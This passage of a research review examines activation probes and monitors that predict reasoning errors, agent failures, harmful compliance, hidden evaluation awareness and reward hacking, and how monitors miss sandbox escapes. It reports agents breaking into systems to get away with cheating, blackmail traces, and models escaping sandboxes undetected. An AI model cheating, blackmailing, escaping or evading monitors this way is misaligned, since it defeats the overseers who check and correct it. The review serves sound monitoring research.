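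Because the centre is computed from the correct steps, distance from it partly reveals which steps are correct. Suppose a trace has n correct steps, and correct and incorrect steps come from the same distribution with variance σ². The average squared distance from the centre is σ²(1 − 1/n) for the correct steps and σ²(1 + 1/n) for the incorrect ones. With five correct steps, the average squared distance is 1.5 times as large for the incorrect steps, even though the activations contain no information about errors. The teacher's score is therefore a poor guide to how much information about errors the activations contain.

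The "student" detector learned to imitate the teacher from activations alone. Its AUROC on ProcessBench was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe. It correctly identified the first error 34.4% of the time, less often than a simple measure based on token entropy (46.3%). When the researchers tested it on activations from a different language model, its AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.59.

The labels also favour any detector that tracks a step's position. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so in a trace with an error, the step number alone perfectly separates correct from incorrect steps. It separates them less well across many traces, because first errors come at different points. A baseline that used only the step number would show how much of the 0.75 comes from position, but the main comparison doesn't include one. The student also reads the whole solution before it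 scores any step, so it detects errors after they occur rather than forecasting them.

### Using the signal to decide when an agent should think

Liang and colleagues studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools and exchanging messages with a user. They recorded one activation per turn, at the end of the user's message, and compared successful and failed episodes on mathematics, programming, and retail and airline customer service tasks from the τ-Bench benchmark. The average cosine between successive steps was lower in failed episodes for all six combinations of task and model, by 0.03 to 0.15. The spread grew faster in successful episodes, although the difference was not significant for the airline tasks.

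Failed episodes were also longer, because the agents retried and stalled. They therefore contribute more late turns to the main comparison, which averages the cosine over each whole episode. Liang and colleagues consider the length confound removed because they take exactly one activation per turn, but that makes the comparison fair only at a given turn.

They then used the measurements to switch the long reasoning of two Qwen3 models on and off during τ-Bench tasks. The success rate rose from 24.1% without reasoning to 39.6%, with 11.2% fewer tokens. The 39.6% is based on the better of two triggers in each of four settings, and both triggers also make the agent reason on the first two turns.

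| When the agent reasons | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| First two turns only | 34.9% |
| Always | 35.3% |
| First two turns, then when the spread grows fast | 38.1% |
| First two turns, then when the cosine is low | 39.4% |

About 11 of the 15 points come from letting the agent reason at all. The cosine trigger adds about four points over constant reasoning. Its threshold differed between settings, and the best value came from a scan of results, so the true gain may be slightly smaller than four points.

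It is also unclear whether the triggers work by detecting trouble. The spread trigger fires when the spread is growing fast, which was more typical of successful episodes, yet it did nearly as well as the cosine trigger. Another policy used no path measurements and made the agent reason when a classifier predicted that the agent would look something up. On retail tasks with the smaller model, that policy reached 39.3%, compared with 39.7% for the cosine trigger. Most of the benefit may come from reasoning on some turns but not others. A trigger that fires equally often but on random turns would test this.

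### How much position and wording can explain

Few studies compare activations with strong baselines as thoroughly as Sun and Kazakov (2026) do in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*. They worked with the same retail tasks but did not measure the shape of a path. Their linear probe uses the activations at two of an agent's tool calls to predict whether the first call's output supplied an input to the second, as when an agent looks up a customer number and then uses it to find an order.

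On 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 episodes, the probe's AUROC was 0.869, compared with an average of 0.491 when the labels were randomly shuffled. Five position features (each call's number, the distance between the calls, the total number of calls and the second call's relative position) reached 0.792 without any activations. Position alone can therefore account for 79% of the probe's advantage over guessing (0.292 out of 0.369). A predictor that used overlapping text, tool names and position reached 0.830.

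The remaining gain over the text predictor is small but probably real, at 0.039 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.063). For indirect dependencies, where one call feeds another through calls in between, the activations scored 0.986, compared with 0.823 for position. On TaskBench, where the agent writes its whole plan at once, position scored 0.891 and the activations added nothing. The probe's value therefore depends on how predictable the order of calls is. Even where the signal was strong, altering the activations at the first call changed the probe's later reading but never the agent's next call.

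### Controls for a claim about path shape

The same comparison can be applied to any measurement of a path. If G stands for the path measurements and B for everything that is cheaper to obtain, the quantity of interest is

gain = AUROC(B + G) − AUROC(B)

B should include the number of tokens or turns so far, since length alone changes a path's directness, spread and effective dimension. If labels vary within a trace, B also needs the step's position, because otherwise a detector can succeed just by counting steps. A forecast can't use the final length or the relative position, because neither is known when the forecast is made.

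B should include an estimate of difficulty and either a good predictor based on the text so far or a probe on a second model's activations, as in the experiment by Zur and colleagues. The test should preferably compare different responses to the same question. Kirin's experiment with Ouro nearly met this standard but did not show a clear gain.

How the data is split into training and test sets matters as much as the baseline. In Masoomi and colleagues' study, the three responses to a question start from nearly the same activation and usually share the same outcome. If they had split the responses at random, the classifier could have matched a test response to training responses to the same question and predicted their label. They avoided this by keeping all responses to a question on the same side of the split. Sun and Kazakov likewise held out whole episodes. Error bars should also come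 from resampling whole questions or episodes, because the 258 responses to 86 questions are not independent.

### Success or failure, but not the next branch

The measurements in these studies predict whether an answer, a step or an episode will be right, and how hard a problem is. None of the studies tests whether the path so far can predict which branch the reasoning will take next. Gjølbye and colleagues came closest by dividing programming traces into 100-token windows and comparing windows with many changes of strategy to windows with few. Directness differed slightly in five of seven models, and the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation showed no clear difference. Because directness and the changes of strategy were measured in the same window, even a strong relation would not have shown that the path can predict a change before it happens.

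Length, directness, curvature and spread depend only on distances and angles, so rotating or mirroring the whole path doesn't change them. In the earlier example, the path's mirror image ends at (4, −3) instead of (4, 3) but has the same measurements. If the two endpoints stood for two methods of solving a problem, these measurements could not be used to distinguish them. They might still show that some turn is under way, but predicting which method comes next would also require the path's position in the space.

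## Recognising harmful or concealed reasoning before the answer

Researchers can train a probe to predict, from the activations along a reasoning trace, whether a model will give a harmful response. This is a yes-or-no outcome, much like whether the model will solve a problem. In a refusal failure, a user openly asks for something dangerous and the model complies. The danger is visible in the request, so a monitor only has to predict whether the model will comply. A concealed aim or belief is harder to detect, because the prompt may look ordinary and the aim or belief doesn't appear in the chain of thought. Probes have so far had most of their measured success on refusal failures.

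### Predicting whether a model will comply

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, studied five open reasoning models that were less safe after reasoning training than before it. They gave the models harmful requests from three benchmarks, cut each chain of thought after every sentence, and had the model respond from each cut. An automatic judge labelled every response safe or unsafe. With reasoning limited to 500 tokens, the 313 requests in the StrongReject benchmark produced 10,263 labelled cuts for s1.1-7B, a model that learned to reason from 1,000 examples.

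Their probe is a logistic regression on the last-layer activation at the end of a sentence, compressed to 50 numbers. They tested it on requests that it had not seen in training, and scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of "safe" forecasts that are right) with recall R (the share of safe responses that the probe forecasts):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on how common safe responses are. On StrongReject, about 27% of s1.1-7B's responses were safe. A rule that always predicts "safe" therefore has a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.43. The paper's baseline guesses at random and scores 0.27, which makes every method look better than it is. The table below adds the always-safe rule for comparison. "Best text classifier" is the highest score among a fine-tuned text model and the benchmarks' harm detectors.

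| Model and benchmark | Always "safe" | GPT-4.1-nano | Best text classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
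| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The probe has the highest F1 in every row, but its lead is much larger for s1.1-7B on two of the benchmarks than elsewhere. For the two R1 distillations, the lead disappears when methods are compared by area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. On the Llama distillation, the probe scored 0.54 and a text-based harm detector scored 0.61, while on the Qwen distillation both scored 0.53. The abstract's claim that the probe significantly outperforms all text-based methods therefore holds well for s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, but not for every model tested.

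The text of the reasoning is a poor guide to whether the response will be harmful, because it often contains signs of both a harmful response and a refusal. In one example, s1.1's chain of thought included statements that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, but the response gave the instructions anyway. Applying a harm detector to the text depends on dangerous content in the reasoning leading to a dangerous response and caution leading to a refusal, and neither pattern was reliable.

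People did little better than the text monitors. Seven computer science students predicted the outcome of 60 traces, and about half of them first saw 100 labelled examples. Those who saw the examples averaged an F1 of 0.52 and an accuracy of 76%, compared with 0.57 and 78% for those who did not. If the sample had the same mix as s1.1-7B's StrongReject responses, always answering "unsafe" would have been right 73% of the time. In interviews, some students said they relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", which had no consistent relation to the outcome. Chan and colleagues suggest that students learned these surface cues from the labelled examples. With three or four people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

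It is uncertain whether the probe detects something that is missing from the text, because it learned from labelled traces of the model it was predicting, while GPT-4.1-nano saw none in the main comparison. The team wanted to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on the same data, but OpenAI's moderation policy blocked it. The fairest comparison, which is also the smallest, used the 60 traces from the human study. GPT-4.1 saw the same 100 examples as the probe and still scored lower. A probe on a second model's activations, the control that Zur and colleagues used, would show how much of the signal could be recovered from the text.

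### How far ahead the forecast reaches

Chan and colleagues also tested whether the probe could predict the response the model would give after more reasoning. Using s1.1-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens, they applied the probe to the first k sentences to predict the response the model would give if its reasoning were cut off up to 50 sentences later. With 30 to 40 sentences as input, F1 was still between 0.50 and 0.60 when predicting 50 sentences ahead. With five or fewer, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.40, which may be no better than always predicting "safe".

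Fifty sentences is a long lead compared with that of many backtracking signals, which are read at the token just before "Wait". But the test covers at most about the first 90 sentences of traces that averaged 239. It also predicts a lasting disposition to comply or refuse, so the forecast can succeed without the model making a particular turn at a particular sentence.

A probe trained only to predict the response at the current cut did even better at long range than probes trained for each distance. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's stance is largely settled early and that later sentences elaborate on it. That is plausible, but the current-cut probe may also have benefited from more training data. It could learn from every sentence of every trace, whereas a probe for one distance had only one example per request.

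When the team let the probe read more of the reasoning, F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 with none of it to between 0.75 and 0.80 with all of it. The curve would be flat if the stance were completely settled at the start, so the rise suggests that many responses remain undecided during the reasoning, or at least that the activations reveal the outcome only gradually. Chan and colleagues report that prediction becomes reliable about halfway through the chain of thought. For the R1 distillations, the curve levelled off instead of rising steadily.

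### Combining many tokens

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often the text of a model's reasoning is misleading about whether its response will be harmful. A safety classifier labelled the reasoning and the response separately for seven models on two datasets, and the labels disagreed in 3% to 12% of cases. In one of the milder cases, a user asked for prank call ideas, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote in its reasoning that the ideas should be harmless. It then suggested pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help, which the classifier labelled harmful. Nothing in this trace suggests that the model hid a plan, and it may have represented the prank as harmless throughout.

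Their probe reads every token of the prompt and the reasoning. A small neural network φ turns each activation into a shorter vector, and the probe keeps the largest value that each coordinate has reached so far:

uₜ = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(hₜ)), taken coordinate by coordinate

sₜ = w·uₜ + b

Suppose that φ gives (0.2, 1.0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3) for three tokens, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0. The running maximum after the third token is (0.9, 1.0), so the pooled score is 0.8, whereas the third token alone would score −0.1. Pooling preserves the strong reading at the second token, which a probe on the last token would miss. The score can still fall later because some weights are negative. The full probe combines 12 to 14 layers in this way and has 46 to 86 million parameters, far more than Chan and colleagues' logistic regression.

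On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, this pooling gave an average AUROC of 0.925 over the seven models and four kinds of training data. Averaging over tokens gave 0.913, and reading only the last token gave 0.720. Single-token readings were unstable, changing by an average of 0.26 on a 0-to-1 scale from one token to the next. Three language models that read the reasoning as text and predicted whether the response would be harmful scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

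These text judges worked under a handicap, because they received only the reasoning while the probe also read the request. The mixture of requests makes the difference important. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 requests are harmless and always get a safe response, and that the model answers 100 of the 500 harmful ones and refuses 400. A detector that only recognises harmful requests, and can't tell at all whether the model will comply, has an AUROC of

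(500 + ½ × 400) / 900 = 0.78

A high AUROC on such a set therefore partly measures how well the probe recognises dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues' task is narrower and harder, because every request is harmful and the probe has to predict what the model will do.

### Why single tokens worked in one study and failed in the other

Chan and colleagues got good results from a single token at the end of a sentence, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that pooling across tokens is necessary. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the training data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues mostly trained their probes on existing labelled conversations, some of them inserted into a fixed template. They trained only one version on the models' own reasoning and responses. Their published scores, averaged over the seven models, show how much this affects the last-token probe.

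| What the probe learned from | Last token | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Existing responses alone, in a template | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Existing conversations, in a template | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Existing conversations, in chat format | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its response | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Chan and colleagues used the last kind of data. Their single-token probes scored between 0.71 and 0.93 depending on the model, so such probes can work, but pooling was better for every model. Because the last token of a template and the last token of a chain of thought are different positions, a probe trained on one may fail on the other. Pooled probes depend less on any one position.

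Both studies include the Llama distillation of R1. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a last-token AUROC of 0.83 for it, and Chan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.58. These results appear roughly consistent. If the probe's scores for safe and unsafe responses were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.83 would give a best possible F1 of about 0.62 when 26% of responses are safe. This is only a rough check because the requests differ between the studies.

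Training on templates would save a developer from generating and labelling thousands of traces for every new model. With max pooling, it came within about four points of training on the models' own traces, though the gap was larger for the two Gemma models, at 10 and 12 points.

### How the reading changes during the trace

The pooled probe gives a reading at every token, so Chrabąszcz and colleagues could follow it through the trace. On average, the readings for safe and harmful responses began to separate where the prompt ended and the reasoning began, with a clear drop when the model was going to respond safely. The team then trained a second classifier on features of each trace's curve of readings, such as its average, slope, last value and largest fall.

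They compared this classifier with the probe's final reading over 112 combinations of model, training set and test set. In the 34 combinations where the final reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the curve's features raised it by an average of 21.7 points. The features added little or nothing where the probe already worked well, as on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations.

Some of the 21.7-point gain comes from better labels rather than from the shape of the curve. The two largest failures were for the Gemma models on Aegis, another safety dataset, where the final reading scored 0.31 and 0.46. A score of 0.31 means that the probe tends to rank cases in the wrong order, and reversing it would give 0.69. The second classifier was trained on the models' actual responses, so it could correct for this reversal, whereas the original probe was trained only on templates. The second classifier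 scored 0.80 and 0.84, so reversal doesn't explain the whole improvement.

For harmful responses, the most useful features described where the curve ended, such as its last value and the ratio of that value to its peak. Two groups of features were enough to reach the best performance. In their results on mathematical errors, erratic movement was more informative. Predictions of harm improved gradually as the probe read a larger share of the reasoning, which agrees with Chan and colleagues' result. Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 tokens.

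### What a false-alarm rate means for rare cases

Activation monitoring would be most valuable when the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful, because a text-based monitor is likely to miss these cases. Both of Chrabąszcz and colleagues' detectors caught roughly 40% of the traces where reasoning and response disagreed, at a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate. The classifier that used the whole curve did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

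As an illustration, take 10,000 traces of which 300 are cases of this kind. That is 3%, the low end of the range of disagreement. At the reported rates,

true alarms = 0.40 × 300 = 120

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,700 = 485

share of alarms that are right = 120 / 605 = 0.20

One alarm in five is correct, and 180 of the 300 cases trigger no alarm. The calculation counts the other 9,700 traces as harmless, though in practice some would be openly harmful and should also trigger an alarm. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.2% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate.

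As with backtracks, the share of correct alarms would fall further if such cases were rarer. The monitor could still select traces for a slower, more accurate system to examine. It could not reasonably stop the model by itself, because it would interrupt about one harmless trace in twenty.

### An unspoken belief about being tested

Researchers can label a refusal failure by reading the response and judging whether it is harmful. They can't do this for a belief that the model never mentions, so it is hard to tell whether a probe has detected one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is an example. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations in 45.5% of cases,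 compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so counting unprompted mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

The paper solves this by building a model with a known label. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to their answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it on edited traces to stop it from discussing evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, the finished model produced the sign in 99.7% of its responses and mentioned a test question in 17% of its chains of thought, compared with 34.5% for the original model. When a system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of responses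 on every dataset.

They then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared. All the detectors came from the original model, so none could have learned to recognise the sign itself. They tested ten linear probes, the Jacobian Lens and Activation Oracles. The Jacobian Lens approximates the later layers to estimate which words an activation makes more likely. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. The table shows the AUROC for the best version of each method just before the reasoning starts.

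| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real conversations | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH, reasoning problems | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Even these medians overstate how well the methods work. Every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, better than any of the three methods. Leaving BBH out lowers the medians to 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the Jacobian Lens and 0.56 for the oracle. The researchers also picked the best of ten probes and 22 Jacobian Lens readouts after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the top score. They tested four directions, three of them from earlier work, built by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about ordinary use. These had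 medians between 0.45 and 0.56, and all four were below chance on WildChat.

Probing activations later in the reasoning generally didn't help. After the start, the probes fell close to chance on WildChat and Triggers. These results suggest that probing is unlikely to show how this belief develops through a trace.

But the sign is an imperfect label. In the original model, it correlated with remarks about test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not with remarks about what a request was intended to test (−0.09). On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model produced the sign in 94% of responses when the system prompt called the interaction an evaluation, but in only 5% otherwise. The experiment mostly tests recognition of exam-like questions, which should be easier to detect than a suspicion that a realistic scenario has been staged. It uses only one trained model, and a detector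 might do better on a belief that training had not deliberately kept out of the text. Still, the experiment is unusual in providing a label for each prompt, and the detectors that performed well on one dataset did not do so on the others.

### Deception and reward hacking

Deception probes face the same labelling problem. The truthfulness probe that Tiwari and colleagues studied read activations from a model instructed to answer deceptively, so the researchers knew which answers were lies. Success there shows that true and false answers can be told apart from the activations under that instruction. A model that deceives for its own aims, without being told to lie, might represent the situation differently. Chrabąszcz and colleagues list deception as an untested extension of their method, so their high scores on harmful requests aren't evidence about deception.

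Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, is easier to study because investigators can often check afterwards whether the model cheated. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect the signal in real time. Goodfire gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Goodfire, the agents were looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

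A signal that accompanies cheating is useful for stopping it in progress or searching a large number of runs, but it differs from a warning that comes before the model has settled on cheating. Once a coding agent has written an expression to return the expected test results, its text and actions contain plenty of evidence, and a probe may be detecting that evidence with less computation. To show that the activations reveal an aim earlier, one would have to cut the run before the first suspicious action, resample it, and compare the probe with a text monitor at the same point. Chan and colleagues did something similar for refusals by regenerating the response after every sentence.

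Goodfire's title also uses the word "know", which is more than a probe can establish. Activations that separate cheating from honest work may represent unusual code, an easy shortcut or a rule against cheating. A good detector could rely on any of these, but the resulting detectors would fail in different circumstances.

Causal evidence can also count against a suspected motive. When Macar and colleagues resampled traces that ended in blackmail, sentences about survival had almost no measurable effect on the outcome. A monitor that flagged such sentences might still predict blackmail well, but it would mislead its users about why the model chose blackmail.

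### Monitors in use

Developers now have practical reasons to look beyond the text a model writes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed at a full account of how neural networks work, now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models may be doing more of their work without showing it in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

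Researchers can look for this unwritten material by translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such method. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Writing h for the original, the process is

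h → description → ĥ

and reinforcement learning trains both models to bring ĥ close to h. A description that leaves out something important makes the activation harder to reconstruct. This is an advantage over a probe, which can only look for a property that its designers chose in advance.

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as an evaluation but didn't say so in its written output. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods. Such checks are needed because the training rewards good reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that are true or even readable. In a separate test, AI agents equipped with the tool investigated a model trained to misbehave better than the comparison agents did. False leads are acceptable in audits and investigations of this kind, where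 a person can discard them later, but not in an automatic monitor running on millions of conversations.

Lindsey argues that improving, testing and deploying monitors that read activations directly is more urgent because models may reason without writing it down. However, none of the detectors for unspoken evaluation awareness worked across all four test sets, which suggests that oversight still depends mainly on monitors that read what models write and do.

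AISI, which tests frontier models before their release, concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make these models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes.

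This result matters for monitoring because a model that needs written steps to carry out a harmful plan must put the plan in its text at some point. As models do more within a single pass through their layers, fewer plans need to be written out, and the activations become the only record of the unwritten steps. The figures don't measure how often models leave out anything important in ordinary use.

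AISI also tested monitors that check only a model's actions. With the developers' safeguards off, researchers instructed models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test did not measure activation monitors, but it shows that monitors limited to actions can miss escapes that a second source of evidence might reveal.

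Anthropic also uses a written check that needs no probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess whether the conversation is harmful. The check takes little compute because the software has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the classifier labelled 300 of 10,000 conversations potentially harmful, the check would correctly flag 234 of them and wrongly flag 97 others, so about seven in ten flags would be correct.

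This result looks far better than one in five, but the tasks are different. The earlier example used only traces where reasoning and response disagreed, while Zhang and colleagues counted all misuse, including obviously dangerous requests. Their check also comes after the response, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer. Harms that the stronger classifier misses don't count against it. The check is suited to finding users who misuse the model, but a model with an aim of its own would be assessing itself, and its written verdict could be as unfaithful as its chain of thought.
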